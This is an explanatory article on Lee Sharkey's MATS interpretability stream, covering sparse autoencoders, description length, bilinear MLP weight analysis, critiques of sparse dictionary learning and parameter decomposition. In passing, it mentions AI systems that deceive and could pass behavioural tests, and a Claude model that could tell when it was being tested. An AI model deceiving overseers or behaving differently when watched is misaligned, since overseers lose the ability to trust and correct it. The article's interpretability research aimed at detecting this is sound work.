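# Lee Sharkey's MATS stream and the case for new foundations in interpretability

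## The mentoring stream and the ideas its projects start from

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs, in enough detail that a person could follow the steps. Lee Sharkey mentors new researchers in this field through MATS, a fellowship programme in AI safety. He became known for early work on sparse autoencoders, one of the field's standard tools, and has since argued that the field needs a different starting point. He thinks researchers should take apart a network's learned weights, not only the signals that pass through them.

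According to his MATS profile, Sharkey worked on sparse autoencoders as a research engineer at Conjecture, an AI safety company, then co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and served as its chief strategy officer. By the time of his June 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, he had left Apollo for Goodfire, an interpretability company, where he is now a principal investigator.

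MATS stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. The programme pairs fellows with mentors for 10 to 12 weeks of research in Berkeley or London, pays a stipend (1,600 dollars a week for the Winter 2027 cohort) and funds some fellows for a further 6 to 12 months. A "stream" is a research agenda led by one or more mentors. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in Summer 2026. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of the programme's admissions, reports about 2,200 applicants for that cohort.

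### Activations, parameters and superposition

A network's parameters are the weights it learned in training, which stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes anew for each word it reads. Goodfire compares the parameters to a program's source code and the activations to its runtime variables. Most interpretability research has studied activations, partly because researchers can easily match them with inputs by running a lot of text through the network and noting when a given number goes up.

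The neuron, a single entry in a layer's list of activations, is the obvious unit to study, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each is active on several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which it can do as long as few features are active at once.

For example, a layer of two neurons has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a later layer measures 1 along that feature's direction and −½ along each of the other two, and a cut-off at zero removes the negative values. When two features are active together, the later layer measures only ½ for each, and when all three are active they cancel out. The scheme is therefore reliable only for sparse features. It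 also makes the neurons polysemantic, because three directions cannot all line up with two axes.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the features from the mixture. It is a small separate network, which researchers train on a large collection of activations from one place in the network under study. The encoder multiplies an activation vector x by a matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. The result is a list z, usually much longer than x, with one entry for each "latent" in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies z by a second matrix to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. Each latent owns one column of that second matrix, so x̂ is a sum of a few fixed directions in proportions that z supplies. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce

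loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second is a charge for active latents, and λ sets the balance between them. A common variant drops the charge and keeps only the k largest entries of z. If all goes well, each latent comes to match one feature. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an early paper that Sharkey co-wrote, concluded that the method could resolve superposition in language models without human labels. SAEs are the commonest form of sparse dictionary learning (SDL). Another is the transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input through a similar list of sparse latents.

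Sparsity is a stand-in for a more general principle that Sharkey's stream names directly, minimum description length (MDL). Under MDL, the best account of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to state. For example, suppose a layer has 100 neurons whose values need 6 bits each. Writing out one activation neuron by neuron takes 600 bits. If four latents from a dictionary of 1,024 can rebuild that activation equally well, each latent takes 10 bits to identify and 6 bits to state its strength, so the activation takes only 4 × 16 = 64 bits.

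A dictionary of 1,048,576 latents might need only three active latents, which is sparser. But picking one latent now takes 20 bits, so the total rises to 3 × 26 = 78. The description also has to include the dictionary, at 600 bits per latent. Spread over a million activations, this adds less than one bit per activation for the small dictionary and about 629 for the large one, which makes the large dictionary's description longer than using no dictionary at all. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey applied this principle to SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression*, which ML Anthology lists as a 2024 workshop paper. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) extended it to a network's parameters in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*.

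### What the stream asks of fellows

In the stream's brief, Sharkey gives a safety reason for this work. He thinks understanding what a system is thinking is likely to be one of the few ways to get assurance about a capability such as deception in high-stakes settings. A deceptive system could, after all, pass behavioural tests. He hopes for similar assurance about how very capable systems will generalise. He is also drawn to the work because networks are interesting and neuroscience is much easier to do on them than on brains.

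There are at least three versions of the brief, none labelled with its cohort. The numbers in the web addresses of the two older versions, compared with the cohort numbers in *MATS fellow selection*, suggest Summer and Autumn 2026, and the contents fit that order. In the earliest version, MATS presents stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), a 2025 method for splitting a network's parameters into parts, only a few of which are needed for any one input. Sharkey writes there that SPD is ready for language and vision models after a long period of work on toy models, and he wants every project to draw on it at least conceptually.

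The earliest brief offered fellows a method to apply, but the next MATS brief leaves open what such a method should look for. By then Sharkey's team had a successor method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied to a small language model. Sharkey reports that parameter decomposition has resolved feature splitting (the tendency of a larger SDL dictionary to replace one broad latent with several narrow ones) and has identified computations spread over several attention heads, the units that move information between words. He concedes that the team, which has always minimised description length, is "not yet confident" that it has the right type of description. His candidate for a shorter one involves manifolds, the curved surfaces on which activations may lie. He therefore wants projects to be guided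 by parameter decomposition, manifolds and MDL together.

The latest brief keeps that framing and adds a second mentor, Lucius Bushnaq of Goodfire. Bushnaq trained as a physicist and worked on all three of the team's parameter decomposition methods and the theory behind them. Fellows get one to two hours of one-to-one meetings a week, compared with the MATS minimum of one hour. The stream has a weak preference for London.

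The entry requirements have grown more specific as well. The two older briefs list science background, quantitative skill, engineering, engagement with safety research and conscientiousness, as "an indicative guide". The latest has nine entries. Among them:

- some earlier work in interpretability or a very close field, unless the candidate is otherwise exceptional;
- experiments that could actually have falsified the candidate's own hypotheses;
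- mathematics beyond the basics, for example compressed sensing, tensor decompositions or singular learning theory;
- hands-on experience with methods such as SAEs, and knowledge of how they fail;
- a view of what reduces risk from AI, and the ability to argue against one's own agenda.

This emphasis is typical of the field. *MATS fellow selection* reports that interpretability streams weight mathematics and research skill heavily. It also reports that application data explain at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, so no such list can predict those ratings well.

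Mentor and fellow choose the project together. "I will not tell scholars to work on a particular direction," Sharkey writes, because in his experience good research needs intrinsic motivation. By contrast, the mentors of a cybersecurity benchmarks stream in the MATS listing for Autumn 2026 say they will assign the direction and leave fellows tactical freedom. The choice in Sharkey's stream is still limited, since a fellow with no interest in parameters, manifolds or description length would have trouble agreeing on a project with him.

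### Reading weights directly: the bilinear MLP paper

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) is the main result on weights from the earlier projects. The work began at AI Safety Camp, another research programme, and MATS then supported Michael Pearce and a co-author, Alice Rigg. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Pearce, who has a doctorate in theoretical physics, worked with Sharkey in the Summer 2024 cohort, according to MATS. He also used SAEs to break down the latents of other SAEs, and description length to choose SAE settings.

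An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is one of the main building blocks of a language model. In its simplest form it multiplies its input by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The nonlinear function is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. ReLU makes the weights hard to interpret because a weight has an effect only when its neuron is above zero, which depends on the whole input.

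Many current models use a gated version. It computes two products, Wx and Vx, applies the nonlinearity to one of them, and multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A bilinear layer is the same thing without the nonlinearity. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), a forerunner of the paper, credits Sharkey with the suggestion, made in 2023, that such layers would be easier to interpret. If wₐ and vₐ are the rows of W and V that belong to neuron a, its value is

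(wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = xᵀ(wₐvₐᵀ)x = Σᵢⱼ wₐᵢ vₐⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

This is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. These weights form a matrix that does not depend on x, so a researcher can study it without running the network on any data.

To explain one output, such as the score for the digit 5, one adds up the matrices of all the neurons in proportion to their contribution to it. Call the sum Q. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, averaging Q with its transpose leaves the output unchanged and makes the matrix symmetric. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λₖ and perpendicular eigenvectors eₖ, and the output becomes

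xᵀQx = Σₖ λₖ (eₖ·x)²

Each term measures how closely the input matches one pattern, squares the result and multiplies it by a number. There are no cross-terms between patterns, and the sum of all the terms equals the layer's output exactly. For example, the product x₁x₂ equals ¼(x₁+x₂)² − ¼(x₁−x₂)². The two squares cancel when only one input is on, and only the positive one remains when both are on at equal strength, so the two terms together act as an AND gate.

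Pearce and colleagues first tried this on small image classifiers for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were sizable. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal top stroke in different positions, the next two matched the bottom of the digit, and the negative ones matched shapes that count against a 5. Separate training runs produced similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors left the accuracy almost unchanged. The eigenvectors also showed that models trained without added noise overfit by relying on stray pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues used the weights alone to build masks that made the classifier misread digits, which is good evidence that the patterns play a causal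 part in the classification.

They also tested the method on a puzzle with a known answer, a classifier that labeled images by their similarity to a hidden picture of a 1 or to its negative. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. In the bilinear version, a single large eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector computed that similarity. The method does not work on the puzzle's original architecture, so the result applies only to the bilinear network, which was built to be readable.

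Language models were harder because it isn't clear which output directions inside a deep model are worth explaining. Pearce and colleagues used directions from SAEs. In a six-layer model trained on simple children's stories, they found a latent that is active on words like "not" and makes a positive next word more likely. It requires both a negation and a push towards negative words, and its two dominant eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, make it very nearly the AND gate above. Those two eigenvectors alone gave values that correlated at 0.66 with the latent's real activation. Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit. In a broader check of three models, the largest with 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 on most latents when the latents were active.

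That figure depends on the SAE. In one test, training the SAE sixteen times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, so the error alone would not have revealed the difference. The dependence on the SAE also means that the analysis of language models still relied on a dictionary learned from activations, even though the interactions came from the weights.

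With equal training time, a bilinear model matched one with SwiGLU, a popular gated layer (a loss of 1.337 against 1.336), though it needed slightly more data. Pearce and colleagues also turned an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters into a bilinear one by fading out the nonlinearity during further training, which raised the loss by only about 0.05. But researchers have to build or convert a model before they can analyze it this way, and perpendicular eigenvectors may be a poor fit where many patterns overlap.

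In later papers, Sharkey and MATS fellows look for a network's parts in its parameters. Brianna Chrisman, a MATS alumnus, introduced Local Loss Landscape Decomposition with Bushnaq and Sharkey. The method searches for directions in parameter space such that a few of them can reconstruct the gradient for any one input, and they tested it on toy models. The 2026 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues has eight authors, three of whom give MATS as their affiliation (Bart Bussmann, Nathan Hu and Michael Ivanitskiy). It applies VPD, which needs no bilinear layers, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

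## Why Sharkey and his co-authors think sparse dictionary learning is not enough

In April 2024 Sharkey published Sparsify, a research agenda that relied on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at almost every step. Researchers would first improve SAEs, then use transcoders to "decompile" whole networks into versions that compute directly with sparse latents, and automate the descriptions of what each latent does. They could then test AI systems for dangerous reasoning by examining their internals. Sharkey planned to spend at least two years on the agenda and thought most of it was achievable.

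Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented that it was unclear whether SAEs did their job. He would bet against "mild tweaks" to SAEs yielding short, understandable explanations that recover more than 75% of the training compute of a model's components. Roughly, researchers measure this by replacing part of a network with their explanation of it, seeing how much worse the network gets, and estimating how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model of that lower quality. Sharkey replied that he wasn't convinced SAEs were the ultimate solution, only that they were the best method available. The agenda had already invited work on a better criterion than sparsity.

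By 2025 his doubts had grown into an argument for starting again. Most of its material is in Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field. The argument has four steps:

1. To reverse-engineer a network, researchers must first split it into the parts it really uses.
2. SDL has practical faults, such as large reconstruction errors.
3. SDL also has conceptual faults, which better training will not remove.
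4. The field therefore needs new foundations.

The review is more cautious than this outline. It has 29 authors, some of whom developed SDL methods themselves, and a note on the front page of the January 2025 preprint describes it as a synthesis, not a statement of what each author believes. The journal version of September 2025 moves slightly closer to Sharkey's position by adding a call for the field to explore "very different approaches", such as parameter decomposition.

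### Does reverse engineering need the real parts?

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing a network, describing what the pieces do, and validating the descriptions. A bad decomposition undermines the other two steps. The obvious pieces are poor choices because neurons and attention heads are both polysemantic, and some representations seem to span several layers. Older statistical methods such as principal component analysis cannot find more directions than the activations have dimensions, so they cannot undo superposition. Sparse dictionary learning (SDL) can in principle, which is why it became the most popular approach.

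But some uses of interpretability don't need a decomposition. A researcher can start from a human concept and look for it in the network, for example with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from activations. This requires thinking of the concept first and choosing the data well, and simple probes pick up correlations that may play no causal role. Sharkey suggested in the Sparsify discussion that an audit for deception might involve explaining only 0.0001% of a network, whereas an interpretability method that stays reliable when developers train against it might need to explain nearly all of the network. The case for finding the real parts is therefore strongest when researchers don't know in advance what they are looking for.

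### The practical faults

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents. Sharkey and colleagues report that this raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. That is far below the 75% in Greenblatt's bet, which also required explanations that people could understand. In the much smaller GPT-2, SAE reconstructions cut performance by 10% when the SAE was trained on data from the task at hand, and by 40% when it was trained on the full range of text.

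Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) report a much better figure in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, where their largest GPT-2 SAE recovered 98% of the loss. That is 98% of the gap in loss between the intact model and one whose activations at that layer are all set to zero. Zeroing them badly damages the model, so the missing 2% can still be a serious drop in performance. Larger dictionaries also brought diminishing returns. Doubling the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 latents lowered the reconstruction error from 2.72 to 2.22, but the last doubling, to 98,304, lowered it only from 1.21 to 1.14.

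Researchers can add an "error node" that carries whatever the SAE missed, but that part of the explanation remains uninterpreted. Much of the errors' size and direction can be predicted linearly from the original activation, so they are not random noise. SAEs may be missing structure that a better method might capture.

Sparse dictionary learning also takes a lot of compute, since a dictionary usually has more parameters than the layer it describes. The latents an SAE learns also depend on its training data. SAEs trained on ordinary web text generally lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats have them. On the other hand, one latent tracked grammatical acceptability more accurately than a benchmark's official labels did.

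These faults are serious but mostly matters of degree. A supporter of SDL could reasonably respond to all of them with more compute, better data and better training.

### Sparsity and the search for basic units

The conceptual objections concern SDL's assumptions. One is that networks represent concepts as directions that add together when several concepts are present. The success of linear probes and SAEs suggests that this is true of some concepts, but researchers have found models that don't represent every concept this way.

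SDL also treats sparser descriptions as more interpretable. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes independently. A dictionary of six latents can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination, can describe it with a single latent. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, although it adds no information and hides that the network represents colour and shape independently.

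Leask and colleagues, including Sharkey, Michael Pearce and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, looked for this effect in real models. They asked whether any dictionary size gives "canonical" units, which are unique, complete and atomic (impossible to divide further). Using eight SAEs from one layer of GPT-2 Small and two from Google's Gemma 2 2B, they moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. If an added latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary was missing information, and if it makes the reconstruction worse, the dictionary now counts the same information twice.

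Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used the cosine similarity between latents' directions instead. For GPT-2, they counted a latent as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close match in the SAE with 768, which shows that small dictionaries are incomplete. One of the 657 was for the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3.

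Large SAEs have the opposite problem. Some of their latents resembled several latents from smaller SAEs at once, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square". To break such latents into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. (Sparsify had proposed using meta-SAEs to group latents into larger units instead.) The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs about the same size as the meta-SAE.

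This is good evidence against the hope that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features, but weaker evidence about what those features are. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and it has its own sparsity constraint, so there is no particular reason to think its parts are atomic. An experiment on decoder directions also can't show whether GPT-2 itself computes with "scientist" and "Germany" separately. Leask and colleagues studied only two models and no very large SAEs, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend either looking for a different method or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

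### A better criterion than sparsity

If sparsity is the wrong target, researchers could replace it and keep the SAE. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, did this with description length. Their simplest formula counts bits as in the earlier example, with 7 bits for each active latent's strength. A published GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, about 65 of them active on each token, needs

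65 × (7 + log₂ 25,000) ≈ 1,405 bits per token

whereas sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the sparse extreme, a dictionary with a latent for every possible 128-token text, but their own formula yields about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest description, by a smaller margin. It also has the advantage of being allowed some error, since it explains only 93% of the variance.

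They then trained SAEs of different widths on handwritten digits and compared those with equal reconstruction error. Very wide, sparse dictionaries learned latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while narrow, dense ones learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits could share, which is close to how a person would describe the digits.

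The same principle gives a rule for when splitting is worthwhile. Take two features, A and B, each present 10% of the time. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent version is always sparser if the two features ever occur together. Its description is not always shorter. Let H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) be the average number of bits needed to report whether something with probability p is present. If A and B are independent, they coincide 1% of the time, and the costs are

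two latents: 2 × H(0.10) ≈ 0.94 bits

three latents: 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) ≈ 0.95 bits

so splitting doesn't pay. If A and B coincide 8% of the time, the three latents cost 2 × H(0.02) + H(0.08) ≈ 0.69 bits, and a separate latent for "both" is worth having.

Sparsity rewards the wrong thing in some cases, but this is a weak reason to abandon SDL, because an MDL-SAE is still an SAE. Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length to choose among trained dictionaries, and they suggest adding it to the training objective next. Sharkey and colleagues also acknowledge a debate over whether feature splitting is a problem, and they allow that there may be no simple proxy for interpretability that is good enough.

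### Geometry, spread-out computation and mechanisms

Another objection in the review is that SDL produces a list of directions without explaining their arrangement. In GPT-2, for example, a cluster of SAE latents reconstructs the days of the week as a circle. The list of latents doesn't explain why the days form a circle, though the circle probably matters to how the network handles weekdays. Sharkey and colleagues think this could be a fundamental problem if understanding a network requires knowing how all of its features relate to each other. If only local relations matter, a list may be good enough.

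SDL also began as a way to find features within one layer. It isn't obvious how to apply it to a representation that spans several attention heads, or how to give a causal account of one that spans several layers. This objection has since weakened, and the journal version credits 2025 work by Ameisen and colleagues with progress on representations that cross layers.

SDL describes activations, but the mechanisms are in the parameters and nonlinearities that act on them. This is the objection that more SDL is least likely to answer. A researcher who knows which latents are active before and after a layer still doesn't know how the layer turned the first set into the second. Finding out takes further analysis, which can be laborious and can depend on the choice of data. Transcoders narrow the gap because they imitate a layer's input-output behaviour, and Bushnaq and colleagues used them as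 the comparison for VPD in 2026. But a transcoder is a replacement that researchers fit to data, so it can give the right outputs without working the way the original layer does.

### A paradigm in crisis?

In a June blog post, *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) traced these troubles to ideas the field had inherited. People often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", a term associated with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn described young sciences as having no agreed theory. In his account, once a science has a paradigm, researchers solve puzzles within it until too many anomalies build up and a crisis follows, after which a new paradigm may take over.

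Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability has always had a paradigm, which it took from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the tradition of explaining thought through neural networks. It inherited the ideas that networks "represent" things and that representations can span many neurons and add together. Its methods are similar too, since switching off part of a network resembles cooling or burning part of a brain. Sharkey considers this inheritance unfortunate because neuroscience has made limited progress with these ideas.

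Within this paradigm he sees two "waves". In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers looked for meaning in individual neurons and struggled with polysemanticity. The second began in 2022 with work on superposition, followed by SDL. The second wave's anomalies include most of the faults above, plus the lack of a satisfactory definition of "feature", which Sharkey thinks leads to many of the field's other confusions. He dates the crisis to early 2025, when Smith, Kramár and others at Google DeepMind published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and made SAE research a lower priority. He suggests that parameter decomposition, which treats mechanisms as more basic than features, could resolve the anomalies "in theory".

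Adam Shai, commenting on the post, rewrote part of the argument with "activation" in place of "parameter" and found that it read just as well. He asked why decomposing parameters is so different from the current approach of decomposing activations. Sharkey replied that he had never called parameter decomposition a new paradigm. He said it keeps most second-wave ideas because it is meant to fix their anomalies, and he expects it to reduce confusion about words like "feature" and "circuit". Experiments would still have to show how the two approaches differ. Another reader worried that a decomposition might produce many components that researchers can explain and one large component that they can't, which would amount to an error node.

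A commenter called TsviBT objected to losing the word "pre-paradigmatic", and asked what else to call a field with no "remotely satisfactory paradigm" for the parts that matter. Daniel Tan, not Sharkey, replied and suggested saying that the field "lacks good paradigms", as in the title of his 2024 post *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms*. TsviBT wanted a single word, so that people could discuss what such fields have in common and how to work in them.

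Shai also asked what difference any of this makes to what researchers should do, and Sharkey wasn't sure it makes much. He had said from the start that the post was vague and partly subjective. The argument depends on the list of anomalies, which would be just as strong without any mention of Kuhn.

### The pragmatic response

Nanda co-wrote both the review and the paper on canonical units, but he drew a different conclusion from these problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that his team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. They were disappointed with its progress, including their own, and found that most techniques worked poorly on long chains of reasoning and on models acting as agents. According to his MATS profile, he had been growing more pessimistic about the ambitious approach since mid-2024.

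The team now starts with what Nanda calls a North Star, a goal that would help advanced AI go well. It then picks a proxy task, a measurable problem that shows whether the work is getting closer to that goal. The team can use any method that works. In his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda pointed to Anthropic's research on a Claude Sonnet model that could tell when it was being tested. Simple steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations, had worked better there than more complex methods.

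This challenges the first step of Sharkey's argument. If a probe can detect a dangerous behaviour reliably, the person using it may not care whether it corresponds to one of the network's real parts. The review's authors grant that "even confused concepts can be pragmatically useful". The pragmatic approach is weaker where no one knows which behaviour to test for. One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argued that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted where theirs would lead.

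Leo Gao, whose GPT-4 result is often cited against SAEs, also defended the search for full understanding. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he called reports of its death "greatly exaggerated" and argued that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. His evidence was progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, including his own group's work on circuit sparsity, which trains models with mostly zero weights so that their circuits are easier to trace. One can therefore give up on SDL as the route to full understanding without choosing parameter decomposition. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both Nanda and Gao, argues that both sides are partly right but missing something.

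In 2026 researchers were still using SAEs and arguing about them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether they beat random baselines, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy in them. Its references include a paper arguing that transcoders beat SAEs for interpretability and another recommending SAEs for discovering unknowns. The second paper's recommendation fits the record fairly well. SAEs have done poorly against simpler tools such as probes when researchers already know which concept they want, but probes don't help researchers who don't yet have a concept to look for.

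## Mechanisms as parts of the parameters: attribution-based parameter decomposition

Sharkey's group published its first parameter decomposition method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025, while he was still at Apollo Research. APD, the forerunner of SPD, splits a network's parameters into "parameter components" that sum to the original parameters. According to the paper by Braun and colleagues, Sharkey had the idea of looking for sparsely used directions in parameter space. Bushnaq developed the test for which components an input uses and the formal link to description length.

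The paper treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, or a vector in a "parameter space" with one dimension per weight. A mechanism is a vector in the same space. Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons in several layers. Braun and colleagues contend that a single vector contains the part of each weight that encodes this fact. Subtracting that vector from the network's weights should change the output on inputs that require the fact and leave it unchanged on others.

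Sharkey and his collaborators look for mechanisms in parameter space for several reasons. Training builds a network by changing its parameter vector, so whatever the network has learned must be in that vector. A vector in parameter space can span neurons, attention heads and layers, so the method doesn't have to be adapted to each architecture. Such a vector can also act on several dimensions at once, which a mechanism for weekdays might have to do if the network represents them as a circle. And since a network has far more parameters than neurons, parameter space has room for more mechanisms than there are neurons.

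### Three criteria and a loophole

Infinitely many sets of vectors add up to any given network. Braun and colleagues narrow them down with three criteria, each with its own loss:

- **Faithfulness:** the components P₁, …, P_C add up to the original parameters θ*. The loss is the squared difference, ‖θ* − Σ P_c‖².
- **Minimality:** a few "active" components are enough to reproduce the network's output on a given input x. The loss is the distance between the original output and the output of a network built from the active components alone.
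- **Simplicity:** each active component uses as little machinery as possible. The ideal measure is the total rank of its weight matrices, where the rank is the number of independent directions a matrix acts on. A rank-one matrix reads one direction and writes one direction.

Rank is always a whole number, so gradient descent can't reduce it gradually. APD instead raises each matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its directions, to a power of at most 1 and penalises the results. Training minimises a weighted sum of the three losses.

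No single criterion is enough. Treating the whole network as one component is perfectly faithful and uses only one component per input, but it doesn't break the network into parts. Using one component per neuron is faithful and fairly simple, but a typical input needs many components, and most neurons are polysemantic. Without faithfulness, one could meet the other criteria by training small specialist networks from scratch, and learn nothing about the original network.

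Those unrelated specialists can also satisfy both faithfulness and minimality through a loophole, which is to add one last component equal to the original network minus all of them. The components then sum exactly to the original network, and each task needs only one specialist. The simplicity loss doesn't penalize the huge last component, because it counts only active components. Braun and colleagues exclude this case by defining components as inactive only if they can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. The specialists fail this test because removing half of them leaves part of the last component uncancelled, which changes the output. But APD only estimates whether the condition holds, because checking every combination is impossible.

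The criteria come from minimum description length. To describe which mechanisms an input uses, one has to name each active component, which takes log₂ C bits, and give its state, at α bits per unit of rank:

bits(x) = Σ over active components (log₂ C + α × total rank)

Suppose there are 1,024 components and α is 6. Two rank-one components take 2 × (10 + 6) = 32 bits to describe when an input uses both and 16 when it uses one. Merged into a single component of rank two, they take 10 + 12 = 22 bits in either case. Merging therefore shortens the average description if more than 37.5% of the inputs that use at least one of them use both. A larger α raises that threshold, and with α at zero everything merges back into the original network. α thus controls how finely the network is decomposed, and the principle doesn't determine its value.

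Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, applied this rule to a car. The steering wheel and the speedometer are both in use whenever the car is running, so APD might treat them as one mechanism. Sharkey replied that it depends on the function one wants to explain. If the function is to get a person from A to B, removing the speedometer might not change the journey. The brakes are an easier case because they matter only when someone is braking. Filan concluded that the inputs have to include situations in which one mechanism is in use and another is not, and Sharkey agreed.

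### One training step

APD starts from random components and improves them over thousands of steps. Braun and colleagues lay out each step as two forward and two backward passes:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and record its outputs.
2. Compute the gradient of each output with respect to every parameter, and use it to give each component an attribution, an estimate of how much the outputs would change without it.
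3. Keep the k components with the largest attributions, add them together, and run the network again with only that sum as its parameters.
4. Adjust the components so that the second output moves closer to the first, while also reducing the faithfulness and simplicity losses.

The attribution of component P_c on input x is

A_c(x) = √( average over outputs o of (∂f_o/∂θ · P_c)² )

In practice k is an average over the batch, so some inputs can use more components than others. According to Sharkey, this works because two half-formed components rarely fit a mechanism equally well. APD picks the slightly better one and the update improves its fit, so APD picks it more often afterwards. In some experiments Braun and colleagues also trained the hidden activations to match those of the original network, since the components could otherwise produce the right output through a different computation.

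The method's weak point is that it uses gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change, to estimate the effect of complete removal. These estimates can be badly wrong for attention. Suppose a head scores one word at 10 and another at 0, which gives the first word 99.995% of its attention. The gradient there is nearly zero, so extrapolating from it predicts that lowering the score from 10 to 0 would reduce the word's share by about 0.05 percentage points. The real drop is 50 points. Sharkey told Filan that his team wasn't committed to gradients and was keen to replace them.

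He also acknowledged that the team searched for values of k that gave the right answer, which it could do because it had built the toy models and knew the answer. This weakens the results below as evidence that APD would find mechanisms nobody knew about. The weights of the three losses also mattered a lot, although larger toy models caused fewer problems.

Each APD component is as large as the whole network, so 10,000 components for a model with 67 million parameters would take 670 billion numbers. In the worst case, the resources needed grow with the square of the network's size. Braun and colleagues answer that a full account based on sparse dictionary learning would need a dictionary for every layer, plus the connections between them, and might take even more resources. That may be true, but researchers can train a dictionary on one layer of a large model and get something useful, whereas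 APD was not practical on any real language model. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), which introduced SPD, three of the original authors named memory use, sensitivity to settings and poor attributions as APD's main faults.

### Five features in two dimensions

The first test was a small network from Anthropic's research on superposition. It squeezes m features into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, then tries to recover them with the same matrix turned on its side:

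x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

With five features and two dimensions, W has two rows and five columns. The columns often form a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If they have length 1, then

W = [ 1  0.31  −0.81  −0.81  0.31 ]
    [ 0  0.95  0.59  −0.59  −0.95 ]

Now switch on the second feature alone, at strength 1. The network stores it as the second column, (0.31, 0.95). Measuring that point against all five columns gives 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. A bias of −0.31 and the ReLU remove everything except the second value, so the output is 0.69 for the second feature and zero for the rest. (A trained network can make its columns longer to bring this closer to 1.)

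The other four columns contributed nothing useful. Replacing W with a matrix Z⁽²⁾ that keeps the second column and has zeros elsewhere gives the same output, 0.69 and four zeros. Each column gives one such matrix. All five are rank one, they add up to W exactly, and the network needs only one of them for an input with one active feature. They meet all three criteria, so Braun and colleagues treat them as the network's true mechanisms. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to break up a matrix, would return at most two parts.

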